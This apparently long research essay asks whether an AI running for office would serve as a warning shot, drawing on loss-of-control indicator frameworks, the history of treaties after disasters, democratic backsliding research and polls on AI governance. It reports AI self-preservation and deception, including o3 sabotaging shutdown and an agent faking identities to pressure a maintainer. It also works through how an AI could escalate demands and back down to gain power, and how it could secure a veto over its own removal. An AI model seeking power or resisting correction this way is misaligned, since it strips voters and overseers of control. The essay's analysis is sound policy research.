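A real bid would very likely produce some evidence that it had served as a warning shot and some that it had not. A legislature might ban AI candidates in the spring and take up limits on training in the autumn, so the first week's reaction would be weak evidence either way.

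### Should anyone count on a warning shot?

In May 2025, the founder of PauseAI US argued against hoping for warning shots. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and she thinks a disaster teaches nothing to people who have no idea what it would mean. In her example, an AI that runs intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it judges that this would minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether the patients should have been on life support at all.

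Her alternative is to prepare people beforehand. She argues that a warning shot works when it gives people information they already know would confirm the danger, in a form they recognize quickly, and points to a suitable next action. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* fits this account. Its writer had read about AI risk for years and found a well-known list of dangers intellectually convincing in 2022, but did little because the risk didn't feel real. In 2026, a swarm of AI agents made it feel real. The same swarm presumably meant much less to people who hadn't done that reading.

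An open bid avoids the moral objection, since an election campaign doesn't require anyone to die, and it avoids most of the confusion in the hospital example. Its weakness is the next action, because the obvious response to a frightening candidate is to vote for somebody else. If enough people do, the AI loses, people feel that the system worked, and AI development continues.

Several readers thought the essay was too hard on the idea. One preferred to speak of windows of opportunity, and argued that people who expect them should behave differently from people who expect slow progress, by keeping policy proposals in reserve, protecting their credibility and building relationships before they need them. The essay's author agreed, but replied that nobody can exploit a window without doing the groundwork first.

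Another reader rejected the whole focus on political will, arguing that accidents are useful because engineers can study them, as investigators study plane crashes, and that safety researchers can learn only so much without them. A failed bid could then teach developers which part of the training had made the model want office. If Anyone Builds It gives reason to doubt this. In August 2025 it criticised AI companies for retraining a model until its strange behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. A company that treated an open bid this way would soon stop the model from seeking office, but would learn little about why it had wanted to.

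Gwern makes a more fundamental objection, that the whole idea is circular. He argues that somebody can always dismiss a supposed warning shot as an "easily patched minor bug". Similarly, one person becomes more careful after a near miss, while another notes that nothing bad happened and takes more risks. Major accidents usually follow a string of near misses that people had an incentive to ignore.

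The events of 2026 partly support him. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found that analyses of that summer's incidents had been either very alarmist or much too dismissive. In February, the institute's researchers had noted that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in products as "glitches".

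One way out of the circle is to decide before the event how much it should change your mind. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AIs are dangerously power-seeking, and that a bid started by an AI itself is five times as likely if this is true as if it is false. Seeing such a bid should raise the voter's estimate to about 36%. Now suppose that pranksters have launched dozens of harmless AI candidates and nobody can tell who started the latest one. The voter might then consider a bid only one and a half times as likely in the dangerous case, and should raise the 10% to only about 14%. Such a small change is rational when nobody knows who started the campaign, which is why reliable evidence about that would be so valuable.

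This also helps reconcile surprise with preparation. The framework requires that people didn't expect the event, while the founder of PauseAI US wants them to have thought about it in advance. People can meet both conditions, just as they can know what a smoke alarm means without expecting a fire tonight. The founder knew enough linguistics to see what a talking computer would imply, and was still astonished when she encountered one.

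Advocates could go further and ask politicians to commit themselves early. One commenter proposed designing demonstrations of dangerous AI and getting the intended audience to agree beforehand that a successful demonstration would require action. For an open bid, a legislator might say now that a campaign with no human behind it would justify, for example, a public investigation of the company that trained the model. Legislators can break such promises, but they would at least have to explain why.

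*If Anyone Builds It* answers "Maybe" to the question of whether there will be warning shots. It predicts that companies will turn even a clear disaster into an argument for progress. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, a company could reply that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Companies could defend a clumsy AI candidate similarly. But the supplement also says that a disaster may not be necessary, and that AIs might start taking the initiative in a way that frightens people. An open bid would be a good example.

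### Where a lawful bid would register

Officials may want something more practical than a debate about definitions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to spot approaching threats. They look for seven kinds of behaviour:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating vulnerable people or the system's own operators
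- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

In one experiment they cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear, how often and in what combination. There are five levels above a baseline of zero. The last column below is a guess at which bids would fit each level.

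| Level | What it takes, in brief | A bid that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours, even in research | A person tells an AI to run, and it follows instructions |
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests | An AI in a simulated town seeks the mayor's office unprompted |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour | One deployed agent launches a campaign that nobody asked for |
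| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two behaviours in one system | An agent campaigns unasked and raises money without permission |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, concealment, measurable harm, or systems that undermine safety mechanisms | Many AI campaigns hide their funding and resist shutdown |
| 5 | Controls fail, correction doesn't work and harm is widespread | A harmful AI government that nobody can remove |

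The paper does not assign a current level, but in August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, where its authors work, placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. The institute linked the case to deception, manipulation and unauthorized resource acquisition. Level 2 seems low, since two behaviours in one system can be enough for Level 3, and three in a single case appear among the signs of Level 4. If this case rates only Level 2, a polite and truthful campaign would be unlikely to rate higher.

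An open bid might not register at all. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate losing control *of* AI, where a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually give it their authority by choice or because they cannot resist. The seven behaviours are mostly signs of the first. Suppose a user instructs an AI to run for office. The AI tells the truth, wins, and persuades parliament to give it a veto over its own removal. People would then have lost the ability to correct it, but until it uses the veto, it may have done nothing on the list except perhaps preserve itself, through a lawful vote.

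A US Senate bill from September 2025 has a similar gap. It defines a loss-of-control scenario partly as an AI acting against instructions or beyond its intended scope. A campaign that an AI started by itself would probably qualify, but one that a user ordered probably wouldn't, even if both AIs sought the same powers.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, comes closer to measuring what matters about an AI in office. It rates events by severity, which covers how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, which covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A campaign launch would score close to zero on severity. Persistence would depend on the office, and voters could estimate it before the election by checking how long the term lasts, who can dismiss the officeholder and whether the government could still function with the AI switched off. They would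 still have to agree that the AI was doing harm, which might be difficult if most of them had voted for it.

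## What earlier disasters and gradual power grabs show

Governments have often had to decide whether a frightening event called for new rules, and their responses help explain when alarm leads to action. Many people never become alarmed at all, and the many cases in which citizens watched a popular leader gradually gain power help explain why.

### From alarm to treaty

Chernobyl is the usual example of a warning shot that worked. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Seven years earlier, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led to no treaty.

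One comparison of historical warning shots tries to explain such differences. The cases were chosen because they were well documented, fairly discrete and often cited in debates about AI, and because they varied in how much cooperation followed. The main ones are the two nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19, and several others are discussed briefly.

| Event | International result | New binding treaty? |
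|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Shared reports and voluntary safety reviews | No |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions within five months | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | Revision of existing health regulations, 2005 | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | No |
| Ebola, 2014 | Calls for better coordination | No |
| COVID-19 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Yes, but without the US or direct enforcement |
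| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | Non-binding declarations at a UK summit | No |

Three of the eight events led to a new binding treaty. That isn't a reliable success rate for AI, because the researchers chose cases partly for variety, and people tend to keep citing events that changed something.

The comparison suggests that an agreement is more likely when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests line up, and a workable solution is ready. Chernobyl's fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and it clearly came from a Soviet reactor. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted and staff who could draft a treaty. Without the agency, reaching an agreement would probably have taken much longer. Even the treaty banning landmines, which was negotiated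 through an unusually fast process, took 14 months.

The ozone treaty needed even more groundwork. Scientists described the threat in 1974, but the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade. By the time researchers found the ozone hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the damaging gases and come to support regulation. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, then pushed for a strong treaty. Countries have since phased out 98% of the substances, compared with 1990 levels.

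Other governments would probably see an AI running for the US presidency as more like Three Mile Island, a domestic matter that Americans could handle themselves. They would follow the news closely, and might change their minds if the same model was already advising their own ministries. Even then, no AI body has the atomic agency's mix of expertise and diplomatic standing, and AI companies have no product like DuPont's substitutes that would let them give up more capable AI and still make money.

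Three Mile Island is a more encouraging example of how one country might respond. The accident released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Officials had contradicted one another, and a film about a similar accident and cover-up had come out 12 days before. The US tightened its safety rules, companies cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. An event that hurt almost nobody still held back an industry for decades, so an AI's campaign launch might also prompt a strong response despite being harmless. But the people who fled thought they were in physical danger, and few would feel that way about a campaign launch.

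Other countries can also take up a national reform later. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the institute. If an AI's bid led only to an American inspection scheme for AI developers, other countries might adopt the scheme after a worse incident.

The five conditions are tentative. The researchers drew them from the same few cases they are meant to explain, and describe the result as a rough map. COVID-19 also does not fit them neatly, since the World Health Organization already existed and the treaty still took more than three years to negotiate.

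A disaster can also lead to a treaty without being a successful warning shot. The Chernobyl conventions required governments to report accidents but did not require them to stop building reactors. A similar agreement on AI might require governments to tell one another about rogue campaigns while companies kept training stronger models.

These disasters also had no supporters, whereas an AI candidate might have millions of enthusiastic voters. Elected leaders who gather too much power are a better comparison in that respect.

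### Power taken by lawful steps

Political scientists call the weakening of democratic checks by elected leaders "democratic backsliding". In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) describes how its methods have changed since the Cold War. In the 1990s, five freely elected leaders suspended their countries' constitutions to seize power all at once. Between 2000 and 2013, this happened in only one democracy, Niger. Leaders now more often weaken the checks one at a time, through a vote or a lawful decree.

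In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election easily and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. Voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a 2010 referendum, and the president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014, a new law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. At Correa's urging, the assembly then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

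Bermeo thinks such changes are hard to resist partly because they are boring. Few people will march over who sits on an electoral commission. Judges and journalists do object, but the leader can dismiss them as special interests or defenders of a discredited old order. Gradual power grabs therefore often lack the "bright spark" that would set off a protest, and they tend to happen where the leader already has a majority and the opposition is weak. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) draws on sixteen cases and also finds that a series of small abuses divides and disorients the opposition. The political scientist Clayton suggests that citizens are bad at anticipating power grabs.

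Comparisons of recent cases give only limited support to the idea that people accept all this because democracy has failed them. Such failure would help an AI running against unpopular politicians, but it explains backsliding only in part: it plays a role in some countries but not in many others, and leaders have generally done the damage without citizens asking for it. If the same holds for AI, officials may matter more than voters. A minister can keep widening an AI adviser's powers without public demand for AI rule, as long as the public lets it happen.

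### What voters give up for democracy

Nearly all Americans tell pollsters that they support democracy. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how much people would sacrifice for it. In a 2018 survey, 1,691 Americans each chose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature 16 times. The candidates' party, policies, profession, age and other traits varied at random. In seven of the contests, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor from the candidate's party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The opponent's profile instead included something bland, such as service on a committee that set the legislature's schedule.

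An undemocratic position lowered a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points. When punishing their own party's candidate meant voting for the other party, only about 13.1% of respondents were willing to do it. Respondents recognized the positions as undemocratic, since the vast majority had rated them that way in an earlier survey. But they cared about other things more, and they punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes.

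Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters dislike both undemocratic behaviour and policies far from their own views. On a single issue, the voters who will always pick the more democratic candidate form a band in the middle of the electorate. The width of the band is *δ*/(*αg*), where *δ* is how much voters care about democracy, *α* is how much they care about the issue, and *g* is the gap between the two candidates' policies. If the candidates move twice as far apart, the band is half as wide.

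A real election gave similar results. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, a candidate assaulted a journalist. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault only in politically moderate precincts.

### How a leader can gain by backing down

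Some leaders not only escape punishment but gain support. In May 2018, shortly before Matteo Salvini became Italy's deputy prime minister, he challenged the president's authority over who should become finance minister. Voters liked the president much more than they liked Salvini, but Salvini's approval rating still rose by 9 points between mid-May and late June. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) offers a formal explanation of how a leader can gain support even when most citizens sincerely dislike what the leader is doing.

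In the model, the leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm. If he does, citizens form an expectation of how far he will go. He then either violates the norm fully or settles for a smaller violation, and citizens decide whether to support him. They judge the outcome both on its own and against what they expected after the challenge, feeling relief if it is better and disappointment if it is worse.

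Let *d* be the severity of what the leader finally does, from 0 to 1, and *e* the severity that citizens expected after his challenge. Let *w* be the weight they give to relief and disappointment. The harm they feel is then

*H* = *d* + *w*(*d* − *e*).

If the leader never challenges the norm, *H* is 0. A negative *H* means he ends up more popular than if he had never challenged it. When *w* is 1, *H* is negative whenever the violation is less than half as severe as people had expected.

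Suppose people expect a severity of 0.8 and the leader stops at 0.3. With *w* at 1, *H* is 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.8), or −0.2. Suppose citizens' liking for his policies, *t*, is spread evenly from −1.25 to 1.25, and only those above 1 want the norm broken, so nine in ten people oppose breaking it. In the model, a citizen supports the leader if *t* + (*t* − 1)*H* is at least 0. When *H* is −0.2, this includes everyone above −0.25, or 60% of the public, compared with 50% if he had respected the norm.

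| What the leader does | Support if only the outcome matters | Support if relief and disappointment count too |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | 50% | 50% |
| Challenges it, then stops at 0.3 | 41% | 60% |
| Challenges it and goes all the way | 30% | 28% |

This works only if people's fears are justified. Citizens in the model are right on average, so an expected severity of 0.8 means that five out of every seven leaders who issue such a challenge complete their power grab, and the other two benefit from the fear those five create.

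The trick stops working if relief matters too little to citizens. In this example, once *w* falls below about 0.18, every leader who challenges the norm violates it severely, so nobody is pleasantly surprised. The trick also fails if citizens know what the leader wants, for instance because he belongs to a party with a firm programme. Nor can a leader lower people's standards if they fixed them before he acted. Polarization can make mild violations rarer, because fewer people change their minds about the leader either way, while making severe ones more common.

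Boris Johnson's suspension of the UK Parliament in 2019 fits the pattern. Only 30% of the public supported it, and his net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled against him, he promised to obey, and by the end of October his net approval had risen to +2%. But Brexit dominated British politics at the time, so relief is only one possible reason for the recovery.

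The model differs from normalization, in which each violation weakens people's reaction to the next. Grillo and Prato argue that normalization can't explain why some leaders back down, since a leader facing a public that reacts less each time would do better to keep going. Both effects could still matter. An AI might win people over by dropping an alarming demand, and they might then barely react to a modest one later.

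### Does it help to start small?

Leaders would do best to commit their worst violations first if they benefit from beating low expectations, and their mildest first if they benefit from going unnoticed. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested both sequences on 4,234 American adults in January 2024. Respondents read about an imaginary governor of their state who shared their policy views and, if they had one, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

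One group saw six increasingly severe violations of democracy, from a ban on election officials taking money from non-partisan charities to a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. Another group saw them in reverse order, and a third saw them in mixed order. A control group saw a governor do controversial things, like vetoing a bill, that didn't violate democratic principles.

Respondents were slower to turn against a governor who started with mild violations. After the first action, 30% would remove a governor who began with the mildest violation, compared with 52% for one who began with the worst. Over the whole experiment, respondents were 32% more likely in any given period to turn against a governor whose violations became milder than one whose violations steadily worsened. A mixed order protected the governor about as well as steady escalation did. The order hardly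 affected how many respondents eventually voted for removal, since only 18% to 19% in each of the three groups never did.

This counts against relief as a practical strategy, though it isn't a direct test of Grillo and Prato's model. In the model, a leader threatens something and then settles for less, whereas Yeung's governor did the worst thing first and then committed more violations. Many respondents had also turned against the governor before there was anything to feel relieved about.

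The high overall removal rate is more doubtful. In the control group, 60% of respondents voted at least once to remove a governor from their own side who hadn't violated democracy, while real US voters have very rarely removed a governor. Respondents faced no opposing candidate, heard no excuses from the governor and answered the recall question after every action. The differences between the groups are more believable because these features affected every group.

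The lack of an opponent in Yeung's study probably also explains much of the difference from Graham and Svolik's 13.1%. People find it easier to reject their own side's politician when they don't have to choose the other side's. In an AI's first campaign, voters would choose between rival candidates, as they did in Graham and Svolik's study. Yeung's study is closer to the case of an AI that is already in office and keeps asking for more power.

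### Citizens who resisted

Voters do sometimes stop a power grab. In March 2019, Erdoğan's party narrowly lost Istanbul's mayoral election and got the result annulled. The opposition candidate won the repeat election by a much larger margin. But Erdoğan himself won a later presidential election. In Poland, the Law and Justice party, which had governed since 2015, kept the presidency in 2020 but lost power in the next parliamentary election, which had record turnout. Riedl and McCoy (2025) introduce fifteen case studies of backsliding, and in some of them democratic forces partly reversed it.

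Poland's experience also suggests that people react more strongly to steps that affect them directly than to steps that look administrative. In October 2016, more than 100,000 people protested against a bill to ban elective abortions and jail the doctors who performed them. The bill would have directly affected millions of people. The governing party withdrew its backing, and parliament rejected the bill three days after the protest. The party also tried to weaken the courts by lowering judges' retirement age, which sounds like a staffing matter. That was unpopular too, but public support for the party stayed remarkably stable.

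### Where an AI candidate differs

The leaders in these cases already held office and usually had majority support. An AI making its first bid would have neither. Research on backsliding therefore applies better to what might happen after an AI gets some authority than to its first campaign.

An AI would also start without a party. Democrats and Republicans could both reject it without helping the other side, so the partisan excuses that Graham and Svolik found should be weaker. But voters would first have to see something wrong with its candidacy, and a lawful campaign is much less obviously undemocratic than ignoring a court. A party that was losing elections might also nominate a popular AI or promise it a government post, and the party's supporters could then stop the AI only by helping their opponents. Politicians who want bipartisan rules would do better to agree on them before a party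 adopts an AI.

Having no party or record could also help the AI, because voters would know very little about its goals. Grillo and Prato find that challenging a norm and then backing down helps a leader most when citizens are unsure what the leader wants. The AI could ask to control a city's entire budget and then settle for a binding say over road repairs. People who had feared a takeover might find this reassuring, even though they would have refused if the AI had asked only for that at the start.

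Public warnings about AI could unintentionally make this easier. If people expect the worst possible outcome, so that *e* and *w* are both 1, any demand with a severity below 0.5 leaves the AI more popular than if it had asked for nothing. Campaigners could guard against this by listing in advance the powers no AI should hold. People could then judge a request by a fixed standard, whatever the AI had asked for first.

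An AI's identity should make its advances easier to notice. Almost anyone can understand a headline about an AI gaining a veto over the city budget, while most people would struggle with one about changes to an electoral commission. That might supply the spark Bermeo finds missing from slow slides. An open bid for the presidency would also start with a very large demand, and Yeung's respondents quickly turned against a governor who started that way. But such headlines would have much less effect by the twentieth AI appointment. Politicians and civil servants who objected to an AI official would also be easy to discredit, because their own jobs would clearly be at stake.

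Bermeo takes some comfort that citizens can win power back as long as some electoral competition survives. In Poland, this took two parliamentary terms, or eight years. That may be soon enough with a human leader, who changes little in that time. But an AI official's developer could replace its underlying model many times over the same period, so by the second election voters might be trying to remove a far more capable system than the one they first let into office.

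## Surveys and experiments on accepting AI in office

An AI can gradually widen its powers only if people first let it have some. Pollsters have asked whether people favour this since at least 2019, and the share who do has ranged from under 4% to just over half, depending mostly on the question.

### Would people let an AI govern?

The best-known early figures come from IE University in Spain. Its *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans wanted AI to make important decisions about how to run their country. Two years later, the university's researchers surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), they asked how people would feel about having fewer national MPs and giving those seats to an AI with access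 to their data. 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was over 60% among those aged 25 to 34, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

The apparent doubling of support in two years may partly reflect a change in the question, which now asked about having fewer politicians and giving their seats to an AI. Many people would like fewer politicians whatever happened to the empty seats. An AI with some of the seats in a parliament would also still need human votes to pass anything, so the proposal fell far short of replacing the government, as The Next Web's headline described it. Opinion also varied widely between countries, with 69% of people in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany against the idea. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so few respondents had ever had a proper conversation with an AI.

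In a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, 41% supported a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control "the majority of public policy decisions". Another 49% opposed it and 10% were not sure. The polling company Rasmussen Reports ran the survey from 31 October to 2 November 2025 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The question, given in full in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), first mentioned that some people want AI to have a more influential role and that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of officials and politicians. It then asked whether respondents would support the proposal "if AI continues to improve".

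That wording favors the AI. It mentions a complaint about politicians, assumes that AI will improve and includes no argument against the idea. The sponsor also had a use for an alarming result, since people who warn about socialism would naturally be interested in evidence that the young would hand power to a central authority. Heartland has a Socialism Research Center, and Rasmussen credits the poll partly to the website StoppingSocialism.com. The Heartland Institute (2025) called the poll "shocking" in its press release. Even with the favorable wording, more respondents opposed the proposal than supported it, and strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 34% to 20%.

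Two more questions in the same poll give further reason to doubt that the 41% reflects firm support. Some 36% would let an AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech and religion, and 35% would let it control all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. Anyone weighing these proposals one at a time would presumably find military control far more drastic than the proposal that drew 41%, but support for it was only six points lower. A fair number of respondents were probably expressing a general mood about AI or politicians.

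The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, asks a milder question in its Global Dialogues. These are online sessions in which people around the world answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. The fourth round, in 2025, had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reported that 38% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. Agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. But it was 36.6% in the ninth round, so the rise doesn't seem to have lasted.

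In the same project's fourth round, 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots *more than* their representatives. If this is the same figure, the conclusion doesn't follow. If people are counted only as trusting or not trusting, the share who trust a chatbot but not officials could be as low as 30%, because everyone who trusts officials might also trust chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives, but the project's other reports give 37% or 38%, which is much more likely to be right.

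People who think an AI could decide better don't necessarily want it to decide. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf. Even if everyone who chose this thought that AI could outperform elected representatives, about nine in ten of the people who held that view didn't choose that option.

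| Poll | Respondents | Proposal or statement | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Europeans | AI makes important national decisions | 25% |
| IE University, 2021 | Europeans | Fewer MPs, with AI taking their seats | 51% |
| Rasmussen and Heartland, 2025 | US likely voters under 40 | AI controls most policy decisions | 41% |
| Rasmussen and Heartland, 2025 | US likely voters under 40 | AI controls the largest militaries | 35% |
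| Global Dialogues, round 4, 2025 | People in 68 countries | AI could decide better than government representatives | 38% |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | People in 69 countries | AI could decide better than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | People in 69 countries | AI decides community matters for people | 3.7% |

The Global Dialogues don't represent the world's population. The ninth round recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of them were under 35. People who sign up for paid online studies are presumably more comfortable with technology than most people.

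### A worried public

Polls about AI in general are much more negative. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow. An AI's bid to run the government would also go against what most respondents wanted. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

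Americans also worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 38% were very concerned about this and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Pollsters asked only how concerned people were, so the combined 73% includes people who think the danger is unlikely but too serious to ignore.

These results don't depend on one pollster's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had all recruited people at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Wording did affect how many people gave positive answers. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% took it, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% said more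 good. Strong feelings were even more lopsided, with 17% in an Ipsos survey calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time this had been a majority. Associated Press and NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. These findings count against the idea, which the Heartland result might suggest, that young people are an exception. Young adults are also hard to poll well online. Roser left out surveys that anyone can sign up for, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Rasmussen used both telephone and online interviews, so this doesn't prove that its 41% figure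 is wrong, but the figure shouldn't be treated as young people's settled view.

Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. An AI that launched its own campaign would frighten the second group most directly. Many in the first group would probably want to know which person or company was behind the campaign, and might worry less if no one was.

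Support for restrictions is already very high without an open bid. In the same poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for US companies, 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A frightening AI candidate could therefore add few people to those who already want limits. It could do more by making those people care about AI as much as prices or healthcare when they vote.

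### How people can fear AI and still want it to govern

Some people almost certainly worry about human survival and would also let an AI make most policy. If voters under 40 were as worried as adults in general, 73% of them would be worried and 41% would let an AI make most policy. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young voters would have to be in both groups.

Survey respondents can worry about AI and still favor replacing lawmakers with it, partly because the first is an opinion about AI alone and the second is a comparison between AI and politicians. Someone who rates AI four out of ten and politicians three can honestly say that AI is worrying and that it would be an improvement.

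People may also picture different systems when they answer the two surveys. Worries about jobs are about AI as companies are building it now, and 71% of the adults Pew surveyed expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. But Heartland's question began with the premise that AI "continues to improve", which lets respondents imagine that someone has fixed its problems. A truck driver could dread losing his own job to AI and still be happy for AI to replace a senator.

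Using AI every day doesn't remove the worry either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and early August 2026, in which 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The polling company Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). Rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

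People also trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. Across the 2025 Global Dialogues, 55% of respondents trusted the chatbots and about 34% trusted the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. A chatbot running for office could be both the helpful assistant on voters' phones and a product owned by a billionaire, and it would do better if voters thought of it as the assistant.

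### Is distrust of politicians the reason?

Frustration with politicians is the obvious explanation for support for AI rule, and a plausible one. Diego Rubio, who directed the IE University centre behind the European surveys, thought the 2019 result "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel" towards governments, as TechCentral reported. Donald Kendal, the director of Heartland's Socialism Research Center, gave The Washington Times (2025) a similar explanation for the views of young Americans, saying they overwhelmingly believe that the system is failing them. Neither comment is a test of the explanation, however. A test would have to show that the people who distrust politicians are the same ones who want AI to replace them, and that something else, such as age or enthusiasm for technology, doesn't account for both.

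Regional differences offer some weak support. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants in Asia had more trust in AI companies and less confidence in government institutions, while in Europe the reverse was true. But this pattern need not hold among people within a region, and the Asian participants who trusted AI companies could easily have been the ones who also trusted their governments.

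Some of the American evidence counts against the idea that people turn to AI out of despair with whoever is governing. In late 2024, under a Democratic president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The president's own party was more confident in both surveys, whereas if despair with the government were the cause, the opposition should have been. Heartland's poll fits the same pattern, since 55% of young conservatives supported AI policymaking under a conservative president. They could have been fed up with Congress or the civil service instead, or they may have associated AI with a president who opposes slowing it down.

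Frustration can also make people want more control for themselves. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% said that a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. But almost nobody wanted an AI to take over the decisions, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do it. Nearly half, 49.7%, preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues so that they could decide.

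An AI candidate would therefore do much better to promise voters a bigger say than a wiser ruler. In the same survey, 77.2% said that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them more likely to get involved. An AI mayor that sent out such reports might be popular, but it would also be choosing what each household got to read.

### From advising to deciding

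Experimenters can isolate the effect of an AI's role in a decision by randomly assigning people different versions of the same case and comparing their ratings. Several of these studies measure three parts of legitimacy, or how far people accept that a decision was properly made. *Input* legitimacy concerns whether decision-makers listen to citizens, *throughput* legitimacy whether the procedure is fair and open, and *output* legitimacy whether the results are good.

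Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich used this method in 2020 to study decisions about the European Union's budget. In the three versions, politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or politicians chose among options that an AI had suggested. People considered the AI acting alone illegitimate and preferred the mixed arrangement to it. But they saw no difference between the mixed arrangement and politicians alone in how fair the procedure was or how well it would achieve its goal.

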